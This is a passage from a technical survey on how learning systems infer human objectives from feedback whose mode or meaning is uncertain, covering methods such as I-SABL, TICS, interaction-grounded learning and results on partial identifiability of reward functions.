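Inferring the horizon worked about as well as knowing it. The listener that inferred it earned slightly more future reward, while the listener that knew it lost slightly less during learning. Both differences are statistically significant but tiny. Knowing the horizon is less of an advantage than one might expect, because people didn't follow the speaker model exactly even when the researchers had fixed the horizon for them.

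Assuming a horizon of 4 did little harm on average. This seems to conflict with a result in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022). When simulated speakers considered only the present patch, a listener that assumed a longer horizon inferred too much from their messages and did worse than a literal one. In the experiment with people, only about a third of the messages were for tourists visiting a single patch, so an average over all messages can hide this problem.

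Compared with literal interpretation, inferring the horizon and the objective together raised the future reward from instructions by 0.42 but lowered the reward from descriptions by 0.07. In the model, speakers exaggerate when this would help the tourist, for example by saying that spots are worth 2. The listener therefore doesn't fully believe descriptions, even though people almost always told the truth. A listener that took descriptions literally and applied the model only to instructions would have earned between 0.97 and 0.98 on these messages, more than any listener in the table. So the error in the model of how people speak reduced the reward more than not knowing the horizon did.

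People in this experiment clicked one button to instruct and another to teach, so the listener always knew the form of the message. The listener still had to infer what the speaker was trying to achieve with the message, which is closer to the problem of telling a literal person from a teacher.

Some recent work assumes that the person intends to teach. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the robot first models a person who acts alone and a simple robot that learns by watching her. It then models a teacher who chooses her actions with the simple robot's reactions in mind, and it interprets the real person as that teacher. For the problems the paper covers, further rounds of this reasoning bring no improvement. A mixture would also give some probability to the person simply doing the task, without trying to teach.

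### Learning from tasks with a known objective

All of these learners need a formula for how people give feedback. A designer who doesn't trust the formulas can instead collect examples labelled with the right interpretation and train a network on them.

*TATIC* (Song, Liang and Zheng, 2026) does this for brief pushes on a robot arm that helps a person take a computer apart. A push can have one of five meanings: move this way, keep a wider safety margin, slow down, stop, or switch to the other target. A network uses the recent force on the arm, the point of contact and the robot's heading to give each meaning a probability and estimate details such as how far to move. It scored 0.904 on a standard measure of classification accuracy, where 1 is perfect.

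The robot then acts on the most probable meaning and ignores the others. That is reasonable for an arm that has to respond at once and can recover from a mistake at the next push. It would be riskier for a robot that was updating a reward function, since the robot would learn from a wrong guess as if it were correct.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) predicts rewards from behaviour without using modes. The method needs a collection of tasks with known reward functions. Each task must include examples of how people behave when they have that objective, and a sample of states with their rewards. One network condenses the behaviour into a list of numbers that identifies the task. A second network takes this list and a state, and predicts the state's reward. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the squared error of the predictions.

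The best prediction under squared error is an average, so with unlimited data the predicted reward approaches the average reward over all the objectives that could have produced the behaviour, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Schwarzer and colleagues prove this, and also that a robot which optimises the predicted reward does as well on average as the behaviour allows. If 30% of the training examples were demonstrations and 70% were pointing gestures, the average would reflect those proportions. The network would in effect sum over the modes without anyone having listed them. Because the network is trained on the accuracy of the inference itself, it would also avoid the problem that Milli and Dragan identified, in which a model that predicts people better infers their objectives less well.

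The guarantee holds only if the network is flexible enough to represent the right answer, training finds that answer, and the sampled states cover the whole space. Most importantly, people must behave the same way when they use the system as they did in training. If they point more often at home than they did in the laboratory, the network will give its interpretations the wrong weights, and the method will not reveal the error.

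Schwarzer and colleagues tested the method on simulated robot arms, using behaviour generated by a program. In one test, the arm had to pick up an object and put it in the right place, but in the examples it only reached towards the goal. A robot trained on the inferred rewards closed 82% of the distance to the goal, compared with 90% for a robot trained on the true rewards. Robots trained to imitate the behaviour ended no closer to the goal than they started.

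The method can also handle behaviour that is systematically wrong. An arm that always reaches for the mirror image of the goal still reveals where the goal is, so the network can learn to reverse the error. Random errors are harder because they destroy some of the information. But the researchers report results for one kind of behaviour at a time, so it is unclear how well the method would handle a mixture.

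The method needs a lot of data for harder tasks. The researchers varied the amount using examples in which the arm circles around the wrong spot:

| Training data | Reaching a point | Picking and placing |
|---|---|---|
| 80 tasks, 100 rewarded states each | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 320 tasks, 1,000 rewarded states each | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| 1,280 tasks, 10,000 rewarded states each | 0.93 | 0.78 |

Each score is the fraction of the distance to the goal that the robot closed. Rewards are easy to compute in a simulator, but collecting behaviour from people on hundreds of tasks takes a lot of work.

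Most of the failures came from gaps in the data. If the sampled states missed a region that the robot later explored, the network sometimes wrongly predicted high rewards there, and the robot pursued them. An imitation learner can reduce this risk by staying close to the behaviour it was shown, but that doesn't work here because the behaviour may only hint at what the person wants.

People may also not behave normally in the training tasks. A researcher generally has to assign an objective in order to know it, and people may express an assigned objective differently from one of their own. Schwarzer and colleagues accept the need for known objectives because behaviour alone generally can't determine both what a person wants and how she expresses it.

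### What the learner needs in return

A learner that sums over modes needs a prior that covers both how common each mode is and how modes follow one another. In the previous section, a learner asked someone ten comparison questions, treated every answer as a demonstration, and reached odds of about 22,000 to 1 in favour of the wrong objective. Suppose it now considers both readings, comparison and demonstration, equally likely.

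If the learner treats the mode of each answer as a separate coin toss, the odds still reach 36 to 1 in favour of the wrong objective and keep growing. If it assumes that all the answers share one unknown mode, the odds are only 1.4 to 1 after ten questions, and they fall towards even as more answers come in. This is because the person never offers trajectory C, as someone giving demonstrations sometimes would. But assuming a single mode would mislead the learner if the person switches between modes. A designer can allow for both cases by giving the mode some probability of changing after each answer.

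The learner also needs a list of modes that includes the right one. Song and colleagues' five meanings don't include "accident", so their robot has to interpret even an accidental bump as one of the five. Adding a mode for feedback unrelated to the objective, as in the mug example, protects the learner from stray items but slows its learning from genuine ones. The extra mode doesn't help much if people regularly use an unlisted mode that looks like a listed one. Sarcastic praise, for example, fits the model of sincere praise very well, so the learner would have little reason to classify it as anything else.

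Finally, the sum takes more computation. With six features and five possible values for each, the mushroom listener has 15,625 possible sets of weights, and the six horizons in its prior raise this to 93,750 combinations. For each one, it must compute how a literal listener would respond to every message the guide could have sent. Meta-choice similarly requires more computation, because the learner must calculate the average outcome of every available mode, including those nobody used, under every candidate objective.

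The number of combinations can also grow with the amount of feedback. If each of 20 items could be in any of three modes, there are about 3.5 billion ways to assign modes to them. The learner can avoid listing them all if each mode is independent of the others or depends only on the one before, but not if people choose modes in more complicated ways.

Baur and colleagues reduce a related computational burden by training a network to produce an approximate posterior directly from the feedback, so the learner doesn't have to redo the calculation from scratch each time. Their network handles several kinds of feedback at once, but each item is labelled with its kind, so the network doesn't need to sum over the modes.

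## Can a learner start from signals whose meaning is unknown?

To sum over modes, a learner needs a likelihood for each mode, and it can't specify one for a signal whose meaning it doesn't know. A burst of brain activity or a trainer's silence might mean "yes" or "no". The usual remedy is calibration, in which the user produces each signal many times under controlled conditions to give the system labelled examples. Several research groups have found ways to skip calibration, but the learner always needs something else in place of the labels.

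### When silence is the only unknown

In the mildest case, the trainer has one key for reward and one for punishment. The learner knows what the keys mean but not what it means when the trainer presses neither. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, sorted trainers by what they did more than half the time:

| Strategy | After a correct action | After an incorrect action | Number of trainers |
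|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Reward | Punishment | 93 |
| Reward-focused | Reward | Silence | 125 |
| Punishment-focused | Silence | Punishment | 6 |
| Inactive | Silence | Silence | 3 |

(The counts add up to 227, but the two user studies had only 169 participants, so some people probably appear more than once.) For more than half of these trainers, silence usually followed a mistake. Treating silence as approval worked best in the Pac-Man experiment, but most of the moves there were good.

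Loftin and colleagues' algorithm is called Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning, or SABL. It assumes that the trainer has a target policy in mind and judges each action against it, with a probability ε of judging wrongly. If she thinks the action was correct, she stays silent with probability μ⁺ and otherwise gives a reward. If she thinks it was incorrect, she stays silent with probability μ⁻ and otherwise punishes. This gives the likelihoods:

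| Response | If the action was correct | If the action was incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | (1 − ε)(1 − μ⁺) | ε(1 − μ⁺) |
| Punishment | ε(1 − μ⁻) | (1 − ε)(1 − μ⁻) |
| Silence | (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻ | εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻ |

The trainer's strategy does not affect how the learner interprets a key press, because μ⁺ and μ⁻ cancel when we compare the two columns. With ε = 0.05, a reward is 19 times as probable after a correct action as after an incorrect one. The evidence from silence does depend on the strategy. For a reward-focused trainer with μ⁺ = 0.1 and μ⁻ = 0.9, silence has probability 0.14 after a correct action and 0.86 after an incorrect one. Each silence is then evidence of about 6 to 1 that the action was wrong, so two silences are stronger evidence than one punishment. For a punishment-focused trainer with the two values swapped, silence is equally strong evidence that the action was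 right. For a balanced trainer with both values at 0.1, silence is not evidence either way.

SABL needs to know μ⁺ and μ⁻ in advance. The inferring version, I-SABL, sums over the possible strategies instead, as the mixture in the previous section sums over modes. It looks for the policy λ that maximises

Σ P(history, strategy | λ),

where the sum runs over strategies and every strategy starts out equally likely. The key presses make this possible. Once the trainer has rewarded a particular action in some situation, the learner knows the right answer there, and it can check how she responded when it did something else. If she mostly said nothing, she is probably reward-focused, and the learner can start using her silences in other situations too. There are usually too many policies to check one by one, so I-SABL alternates between two steps. It estimates how plausible each strategy is, given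 its best guess at the policy, and then improves the policy, given those estimates.

Loftin and colleagues asked students and amateur dog trainers to teach an animated dog to chase rats away from a cornfield. The rats came from 12 points, and the dog could run in four directions. SABL learned the whole policy in 53% of sessions, while two learners that treated the feedback as numerical reward did so in 17% and 19%. In a second study, with dog trainers only, I-SABL succeeded in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. I-SABL was no faster than SABL at learning half or three-quarters of the policy. Its advantage came later, as one would expect if it first needs some feedback to work out the trainer's strategy. The size of that advantage is uncertain because only 26 people in the second study finished training at least one dog. SABL had also done as well in the first study as I-SABL did in the second.

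Experiments with simulated trainers show more clearly how much a wrong assumption harms learning. The trainers taught one of 192 policies on a 15 × 15 grid, and the table shows the average number of steps before the learner identified the right one. "Failed" means that the learner did not identify it in most runs.

| Simulated trainer | I-SABL | SABL, assuming balanced | SABL, assuming reward-focused | SABL, assuming punishment-focused |
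|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 44 | 47 | 67 | 66 |
| Reward-focused | 69 | 153 | 65 | Failed |
| Punishment-focused | 76 | 191 | Failed | 51 |

Ignoring silence makes a learner take longer, but a learner that wrongly counts each silence after a mistake as approval may never recover. I-SABL avoids this error, with a modest drawback.

These simulated trainers followed I-SABL's model exactly, including its assumption that a trainer's strategy never changes. But the people who trained virtual dogs in earlier experiments gave less praise as the dog improved. If a trainer rewards every correct step at first and later falls silent because the learner is doing well, I-SABL will already have classed her as reward-focused and will treat her silence as criticism.

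### Testing every candidate task

Brain signals and unfamiliar words are harder, because the learner has no key presses to start from. Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues, in *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions* (2014), solve this problem for a machine that has a list of possible tasks. Their method builds on a 2011 system by Lopes, Cederborg and Oudeyer, which learned a task and the meanings of symbols together but needed some known symbols to begin with. In 2013, Grizou, Lopes and Oudeyer removed that requirement and extended the system to signals that don't come as ready-made symbols.

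The idea is that a user's signals will look consistent if the machine has the right task in mind and inconsistent if it doesn't. Here is a simplified version of the paper's example. A machine moves around a T-shaped corridor, and its user wants it to reach one of the two ends of the top bar. After each move she says "ba" or "do". One of these means "correct" and the other "incorrect", but the machine doesn't know which. It labels each sound twice, once for each possible goal:

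| Move | Sound | Label if the goal is on the left | Label if the goal is on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left along the bar | ba | Correct | Incorrect |
| Right along the bar | do | Incorrect | Correct |
| Up the trunk | ba | Correct | Correct |
| Down the trunk | do | Incorrect | Incorrect |

If the goal is on the left, "ba" always means "correct" and "do" always means "incorrect". If it is on the right, each sound has both meanings. The machine can therefore conclude that the goal is on the left, and it has also learned what the two sounds mean.

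Real signals are noisier than this, so Grizou and colleagues score the consistency of each candidate task in four steps:

1. Work out the best action in every state for that task.
2. Label each past signal "correct" if the machine had taken the best action and "incorrect" otherwise, allowing for occasional mistakes by the user.
3. For each signal, train a classifier on all the other signals and their labels, then calculate how probable this signal is, given its own label.
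4. Multiply these probabilities together.

Leaving out the signal under test matters because a flexible classifier could otherwise fit even wrong labels. The calculation also accounts for how often the classifier makes mistakes. The machine accepts a task once that task is at least nine times as likely as any other. It then treats the accepted task's labels as true, so it starts the next task with a working classifier.

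### Planning to learn the task and the signals together

What the machine learns depends on where it goes. If it only moves left and right along the bar, both goals fit the feedback perfectly, because "ba" could mean "correct" with the goal on the left or "incorrect" with the goal on the right. If it only moves up and down the trunk, it learns what the words mean but gets no information about the goal. It has to move along both the trunk and the bar to work out which goal is right.

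A machine that already understood the signals could look for actions that are correct under one candidate task and incorrect under another, such as a step to the left. With unknown signals this isn't enough. After several moves along the bar, both hypotheses predict that the next step to the left will produce a "ba", and they differ only in what "ba" means, which the machine can't observe. A step down the trunk is incorrect under both hypotheses, but one predicts that the user will signal this with "do" and the other with "ba". Grizou and colleagues therefore send the machine towards actions for which the candidate tasks predict different signals, giving more weight to the more plausible tasks.

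The researchers tested this on a 5 × 5 grid with 25 possible goals. A machine that always pursued the most likely goal rarely found out which one was right. Planning with uncertainty about both the task and the signals worked better than planning with uncertainty about the task alone. Random movement also did fairly well, which they attribute to the open layout of the grid. They expect planning to matter more in a complicated maze.

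The main test used *error-related potentials*, brain responses that differ depending on whether a person has just seen a correct or incorrect action. Volunteers in an earlier study had watched a device move towards or away from a goal while electrodes recorded their brain activity. Systems that use these signals normally need 30 to 40 minutes of calibration, after which they classify about 80% of the signals correctly.

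In one run with recordings of this quality, the machine identified its first task after 85 steps and its second after 134, well before a standard 400-step calibration would have finished. With the clearest recordings, it completed about 20 tasks in 500 steps. Every first task it identified was correct. Systems calibrated on 200 to 400 examples got their first task right about three-quarters of the time with the clearest recordings and at most half the time with the noisiest. This comparison is a little unfair to calibration, because the calibrated classifiers never updated afterwards. A designer could also combine the two methods.

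The method also needs signals of reasonable quality. When Grizou and colleagues generated artificial signals that even a trained classifier could sort only 50–60% correctly, the machine could not settle on a task within 500 steps.

Recorded signals can't show how people react to the machine's mistakes, perhaps by changing their signals when they think it has misunderstood. Grizou's thesis, *Learning from Unlabeled Interaction Frames*, provides some evidence from live use. In one study, several people controlled a virtual device with their brain signals without a calibration phase. In another, a teacher used speech to teach a robot to pick up and place objects. The thesis also covers signals that mean "go left" or "go up" instead of "correct" or "incorrect", although more possible meanings require more examples.

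### Learning gestures from known feedback

A robot doesn't need a list of tasks if it has another way to tell whether it is succeeding. In *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*, Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020) study a robot that can recognise a teacher's gestures and knows that each one is an instruction, but doesn't know which action it stands for. The robot can evaluate its actions using either a designer's reward function or feedback from the teacher that it already understands, such as a nod or a shake of the head.

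Their system, TICS, has four parts:

- The *task model* learns which action is best in each state, using the reward function, the feedback or both.
- The *contingency model* counts which gestures the teacher has made in each state and remembers the most common one.
- The *instruction model* stores a probability for each possible meaning of each gesture. When the task model raises or lowers its preference for an action in some state, the instruction model makes the same change for the gesture that belongs to that state.
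- The *shaping component* compares the two models' suggestions and follows whichever model is more confident, measured by the gap between its best and second-best actions.

Suppose the teacher points left in 50 different states. Once the robot has discovered in a few of them that moving left is correct, it can guess that the same is true in the rest. Without gestures, it has to learn a preference for every action in every state, which comes to 7,776 preferences in Najar and colleagues' largest task, with 864 states and nine actions. With nine gestures, it only has to learn 81 preferences, one for each action under each gesture, and remember one gesture per state, for a total of 945 items.

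The researchers simulated 1,000 training sessions for each of two tasks, sorting objects and finding the way through a maze. The table shows the number of steps by which 99% of the successful sessions had succeeded, when the teacher gave a correct gesture in every state.

| How the robot evaluates its actions | Sorting, without gestures | Sorting, with gestures | Maze, without gestures | Maze, with gestures |
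|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's feedback | 503 | 103 | 393 | 39 |
| Reward function | 2,476 | 1,298 | 25,000 | 3,011 |

With only a reward function and no gestures, 716 of the sorting sessions came within one step of the best solution but never reached it. Gestures also reduced the teacher's work. The most signals any session needed fell from 563 to 159 in the sorting task and from 568 to 227 in the maze.

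The gestures sometimes slowed learning. In the maze, when the robot had only a reward function and the teacher gestured in half of the states, learning took 67,000 steps, compared with 25,000 without gestures. This happened because some states had two equally good actions. The teacher might point right in a state where the robot had already discovered that going down was just as good, and the robot would then conclude that pointing right means "go down". The problem disappeared in a simplified maze with only one best action in each state. It also disappeared when the teacher gave feedback, because she could then correct the misunderstanding.

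Wrong gestures slowed the robot down too. With teacher feedback and 30% of the gestures wrong, the maze took only 253 steps, and sorting was still faster in more than 90% of sessions. With half the gestures wrong, the robot would have done better in both tasks by ignoring them. But gestures made it much less sensitive to mistakes in the feedback. When 30% of the nods and shakes were wrong, the maze took 5,681 steps without gestures and 135 with them, because each gesture combined evidence from many states.

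Najar and colleagues then taught a real robot to sort objects. The robot learned the 864-state version within 24 minutes with gestures, whereas without them it had not fully learned the task after an hour. But the only teacher was the paper's first author, who used one gesture for each action and could see on a screen which gesture the robot had associated with the current state. People with no knowledge of the system may be less consistent.

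### Inferring a hidden reward from statistics

Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning*, do without a list of tasks or a second source of feedback. They use assumptions about the statistics of the signals instead. In Interaction-Grounded Learning, or IGL, each round has four parts:

- The *context*, x, is what the learner sees before it acts, such as a picture of a handwritten digit.
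- The *action*, a, is what the learner does, such as naming a digit.
- The *hidden reward*, r, is 1 if the action was right and 0 if it was wrong. The learner never sees it.
- The *feedback vector*, y, is a list of numbers that the learner sees afterwards, such as a recording of the user's voice or brain activity.

The learner looks for a policy, π, and a *decoder*, ψ, which turns the feedback into an estimate of the hidden reward between 0 and 1. It can't simply look for the pair with the highest decoded reward, because a decoder that always outputs 1 makes every policy look perfect. Xie and colleagues instead compare the policy with one that the designer knows to be bad, such as acting at random:

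score = average decoded reward of π − average decoded reward of the bad policy.

They also assume *conditional independence*: once we know whether the action was right, the context and the action tell us nothing more about the feedback. A user who groans at mistakes has to groan in the same range of ways at every mistake. Let V(π) be the policy's true success rate, and let ψ₁ and ψ₀ be the decoder's average outputs after successes and failures. The policy's average decoded reward is then

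V(π) · ψ₁ + (1 − V(π)) · ψ₀.

Subtracting the same expression for the bad policy gives

score = (V(π) − V(bad)) × (ψ₁ − ψ₀).

Under conditional independence, neither ψ₁ nor ψ₀ depends on the policy. So if a decoder gives successes even slightly higher numbers than failures, a policy with a higher true success rate will get a higher score.

The learner could still confuse success with failure, because the score is also positive when both brackets are negative. This happens when the decoder mistakes failure for success and the policy fails as often as it can. With ten possible digits, random guessing succeeds 10% of the time. A perfect policy with a perfect decoder scores (1 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.9, while the reversed pair scores (0 − 0.1) × (−1) = 0.1. The correct pair scores higher because random guesses usually fail, so the learner can identify it. With only two possible actions, random guessing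 succeeds half the time and both pairs score 0.5, so the learner can't tell which is correct.

In the researchers' test, the feedback was a picture of a handwritten 1 after a correct guess and a handwritten 0 after a wrong one. After 60,000 random guesses, the learner named 82.2% of new digits correctly. A learner that saw the reward itself reached 85.6%, and one that saw the right answers reached 90.6%.

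This test would also have been easy for a learner that only sorted the feedback pictures into two groups, but Xie and colleagues show that sorting doesn't work in general. They describe ten versions of the task, one for each digit that could mean success. In the version for 3, a correct guess produces a picture of a 3 and a wrong guess produces any other digit. Random guesses are right a tenth of the time, so all ten digits appear equally often in every version, and the pictures alone don't show which digit means success. The learner also has to look at which contexts and actions came before each picture.

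### When the feedback contains the action

Conditional independence often fails. If a screen shows someone the number 7, a recording of their brain activity will contain traces of seeing a 7 as well as their reaction to whether 7 was right. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* (Xie, Saran and colleagues, 2022) shows that the original method can then choose a useless policy.

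In their example, there are ten contexts and ten actions, and each action is right in one context. The feedback is the number of the action, plus one if the action was right. (After 10, the count starts again.) A perfect policy takes every action equally often, so it produces every feedback number equally often. Random guessing does the same, so the perfect policy scores 0 with any decoder. Now take a policy that always chooses action 1. It is right only a tenth of the time, and its feedback is 1 in the other nine-tenths. With a decoder that treats 1 as success, it scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the learner prefers it to the perfect policy. (The paper uses a decoder that treats 2 as success and gives a score of 0.9, but that pair would score 0. The conclusion still holds.)

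The new method learns a separate decoder for each action. In the rounds where the learner showed a 7, for example, every recording contains the same traces of seeing a 7, but whether 7 was right varies with the context. Xie and colleagues now assume only that, for a given action, the context affects the feedback through the reward alone. Any connection between context and feedback in these rounds must therefore come from the reward. The learner fits one function to the context and another to the feedback so that their outputs are as strongly correlated as possible, then uses the function of the feedback as the decoder.

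The decoder might still have right and wrong swapped. The learner checks how often the decoder would label random guesses of 7 as right. If this happens more than half the time, the learner reverses the decoder. For this step, the designer has to know, for each action, whether random guessing is right clearly less or clearly more than half the time.

Across 271 public datasets, with feedback that consisted of the action and the reward, the new method chose the right category 35.7% of the time, compared with 15.7% for the original. The original did worse than always choosing the same category, which would have scored 25.3%. A learner that saw the reward directly scored 58.0%. On the 83 largest datasets, the new method reached 50.1%, which suggests that many of its failures came from a lack of data.

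The researchers also simulated a person who imagines a 7, 8 or 9 while a computer tries to guess the number from brain scans. The new method was right 89% of the time with 1% noise in the feedback and 64% with 10% noise. The original method stayed at chance, about one in three. A simulator generated these signals from real brain data, so the experiment doesn't show how well either method would work with a person in the scanner.

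### Noise, different users and longer interactions

Later work relaxes other parts of the original assumption. *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Hu, Farnia and Leung, 2024) handles noisy feedback by making conditional independence a goal for the decoder. The method uses *mutual information*, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. It looks for a decoded reward such that, once the reward is known, the context and action reveal as little more as possible about the feedback. It also favours decoded rewards that depend on the context and action, so that the decoder doesn't just track noise. In the paper's tests, this worked better than the original method when the feedback was noisy.

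People also react differently to the same outcome. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (2022) applies the approach to recommender systems, where the feedback can depend on the user. It adds a third value for the hidden reward. Someone who ignores a recommendation may be indifferent or may dislike it, and a learner with only two values has to treat these as the same.

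*Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (2024) provides guarantees for feedback that depends on the context, using a method that infers the action from the feedback. If one of ten replies pleases a user and the learner picks replies at random, a pleased reaction can only have followed that one reply, while a displeased reaction could have followed any of the other nine. So feedback that points strongly to a single action is a sign of success, whatever form the user's reactions take. Like the earlier methods, this one works only if success is rare.

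All of these methods treat each action as a separate round. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback*, extend the approach to a series of actions with one reaction at the end, as when a user judges a conversation by its final reply. They assume that the reaction depends on the user's context, the final state and whether the result was good, but not on how the learner got there. Some users do care about that, for instance if the learner asked them unnecessary questions first. Zhang, Luo and colleagues prove that the learner's average shortfall shrinks towards zero, but halving the guaranteed shortfall takes about 16 times as many conversations. The designer also has to supply the value of any state where every reply is equally good or bad, because feedback from such a state can't show how good it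 is.

### What replaces the labels

The methods differ mainly in what the designer has to provide:

| Method | What the designer provides instead of labels | When it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| I-SABL | Reward and punishment keys with known meanings | The trainer's strategy changes |
| Grizou and colleagues' consistency method | A list of tasks that includes the right one | The right task is missing, or two tasks explain the signals equally well |
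| TICS | A reward function, or feedback that the robot already understands | The robot and the teacher prefer different actions that are equally good |
| IGL | Assumptions about what affects the feedback and how often random actions succeed | The feedback depends on something else, or random actions succeed too often |

A learner needs much less data when it is given a list of possible tasks. Grizou and colleagues' machine could pick one of 25 goals in under 100 steps, while the first IGL learner used 60,000 rounds. The problems are too different for a fair comparison, but a machine that only has to choose among 25 options has less to learn than one that has to build a policy and a decoder from scratch. Listing the possible tasks is easy when the goal is to reach a square on a grid, but much harder when it is to tidy a kitchen the way its owner likes.

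TICS needs no list, but the reward function or the known feedback already determines the objective, and the gestures help the robot reach it sooner. The robot can correct a misunderstood gesture as long as it has reliable feedback, which makes TICS the safest of these methods, but it is also the least useful for learning what someone wants when they give only gestures.

IGL requires the least of the user, but its assumptions are hard to check without seeing the hidden reward. A designer may get no warning that they are wrong, because the original method will give a high score to a useless policy when the feedback contains the action. Collecting a small set of labelled examples is a sensible precaution, even though the method is meant to avoid labels.

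In *First Contact*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) train an interface that turns a user's raw signals into the actions of a robot or computer, without inferring the user's objective. The interface starts from a random mapping. They assume that people's commands become less noisy as an interface becomes more intuitive, whatever the task, so they adjust the interface to increase the mutual information between the commands and what happens next. It learned a usable mapping in under 30 minutes with a person. Because only the person knows the objective, the system can carry out commands but has no reward function to use when the person stops giving them.

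Most of these learners are also given the mode of the signals, though not their meaning. TICS treats a gesture as an instruction about the next action, and an IGL learner treats feedback as a reaction to what it has just done. If a user groans in anticipation of a mistake, an IGL learner will attribute the groan to the action before it. Grizou and colleagues' method could in principle handle an unknown mode as well, by testing every combination of task and mode for consistency. That would multiply the number of hypotheses and increase the chance that a wrong combination fits the signals as well as the right one.

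## When can the objective not be recovered, however much feedback arrives?

Even with unlimited feedback, a learner may find several reward functions that explain all of it equally well. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call a reward function *partially identifiable* in this case. The ambiguity is harmless if the same actions are best under all of these functions. Otherwise, more feedback of the same kind won't determine which actions are best. The paper works out how much ambiguity remains under each feedback mode when the learner knows the mode and has a correct model of the person. Hiding the mode can't reduce that ambiguity and may increase it.

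### Changes that feedback cannot reveal

Skalse and colleagues treat a mode as a rule that turns a reward function into the feedback a person with that reward function would give in the long run. If two reward functions lead to the same feedback, no amount of it can tell them apart. The researchers therefore looked for changes to a reward function that leave the feedback as it was. Four kinds matter most:

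- *Scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- *Potential shaping* gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the reward for a step from s to s′ into R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the discount factor. The potential has to be zero where the task ends. The extra terms then cancel from one step to the next, so every trajectory from the same starting state gains or loses the same amount.
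- *Redistribution* applies to actions with random outcomes. It raises the reward for one outcome and lowers it for another, so that the average stays the same.
- An *optimality-preserving* change is any change that keeps the same actions best in every state. The other three are special cases.

Potential shaping explains the earlier corridor example, where every step has a reward of −1. If the potential of each state is minus the number of steps to the goal and there is no discounting, then from two steps away the shaped reward is −1 + (−1) − (−2) = 0 for a step forward and −1 + (−3) − (−2) = −2 for a step back. These are the optimal advantages that Knox and colleagues' learner wrongly treated as rewards.

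The table shows what unlimited feedback leaves open. It omits rewards for steps that can never happen, which no feedback reveals.

| Feedback | Changes it cannot detect |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by someone who never makes a mistake | Any change that keeps the same actions best in the states she visits |
| Demonstrations by someone who follows the Boltzmann model | Potential shaping and redistribution |
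| Boltzmann comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping, if all starting states have the same potential |
| Boltzmann comparisons of fragments of any length | None |
| Comparisons of fragments without mistakes | Scaling, and in some environments much more |

Demonstrators who sometimes make mistakes reveal more about their objective than perfect ones do. In the dog example, the dog could walk through the green squares (worth 0), take a detour (6) or take the best route (10). A perfect demonstrator always takes the best route, so the learner never finds out which of the other two is worse. A Boltzmann demonstrator sometimes takes the detour and occasionally walks through the green squares, and the frequencies show how far apart the three routes are in value. The same is true of comparisons. If someone always prefers A to B, A could be better by any amount, but if she has a β of 1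 and prefers A 73% of the time, A is better by one point.

This advantage depends on the mistakes following the formula. Skalse and colleagues stress that their results for noisy comparisons rely heavily on the exact structure of the noise. They also assume the learner knows β. If it doesn't, it can't detect scaling either, though scaling never changes which action is best.

The table entry is "None" because the person here may also compare clips of different lengths, including a single step with no step at all. Comparisons between clips of equal length can't show where zero is. Whether she prefers the step to no step shows whether its reward is positive, but it is hard to imagine many people answering that question sensibly.

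### When the ambiguity is harmless

How the designer will use the reward function determines what the learner needs to know. All four changes leave the same actions optimal in the environment where the person gave the feedback. If the robot only has to behave optimally there, most modes can provide enough information.

Even without mistakes, comparisons between outcomes give only their order, which may not be enough to choose well when outcomes are random. Suppose a robot knows only that someone prefers A to B and B to C, and it must choose between a certain B and an even chance of A or C. If the rewards for A, B and C are 10, 9 and 0, it should take B. If they are 10, 1 and 0, it should gamble. Both sets of rewards produce the same answers to every comparison between two outcomes.

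An error that demonstrations cannot reveal in one environment can change the robot's behaviour in another. Suppose a robot puts mugs on a wobbly tray, and each mug is equally likely to slide to the left edge or the right edge. The person gives both outcomes a reward of 1, but the learner infers 10 for left and −8 for right. The average is still 1, so no demonstration with this tray can reveal the error. On a second tray, where mugs always slide right, the robot will not put a mug down.

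Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward function inferred in one environment can be arbitrarily wrong in another. If an action's outcome probabilities differ between the two environments, then for any average reward we choose, some reward function fits all the demonstrations and gives the action that average in the new environment. The proof assumes that rewards can depend on an action's outcome as well as the action. A designer who rules this out prevents redistribution, which is shifting reward between an action's outcomes without changing its average in the old environment, but doing so makes an assumption about what the person cares about.

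Potential shaping transfers better, but it can also fail. Moving the goal to the other end of the corridor made the robot walk the wrong way, because the old potential isn't zero at the new goal and so in effect penalises the robot for arriving.

### How each mode narrows the weights

In the earlier example from Larian and colleagues, unlimited comparisons narrowed the possible weights more than any other mode of feedback. They prove that this holds whenever the reward is a weighted sum of features and the teacher makes no mistakes. Demonstrations and corrections compare only trajectories that begin in the same state, and a stop provides evidence only about features along the robot's own trajectory. If someone stops a robot at the edge of lava, the robot learns nothing about the grass across the room.

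Narrowing the range of possible weights further doesn't necessarily improve the robot's behaviour in the same environment. A full set of perfect demonstrations already shows which actions are best there, so the extra precision from comparisons helps only if the robot moves to a different environment.

Even comparisons can't distinguish two objectives that differ only in situations that never arise in the environment. Suppose the mug robot's reward depends on two features, the mug's distance from the middle of the table and its distance from a laptop, and the laptop always sits in the middle of the table. The two distances are always equal, so all feedback depends only on the sum of their weights. Weights of −3 and 1 have the same sum as weights of 1 and −3, so both pairs produce the same feedback, which favours keeping the mug near the middle of the table. If someone moves the laptop to a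 shelf, the first pair still keeps the mug near the middle of the table, but the second sends it towards the laptop.

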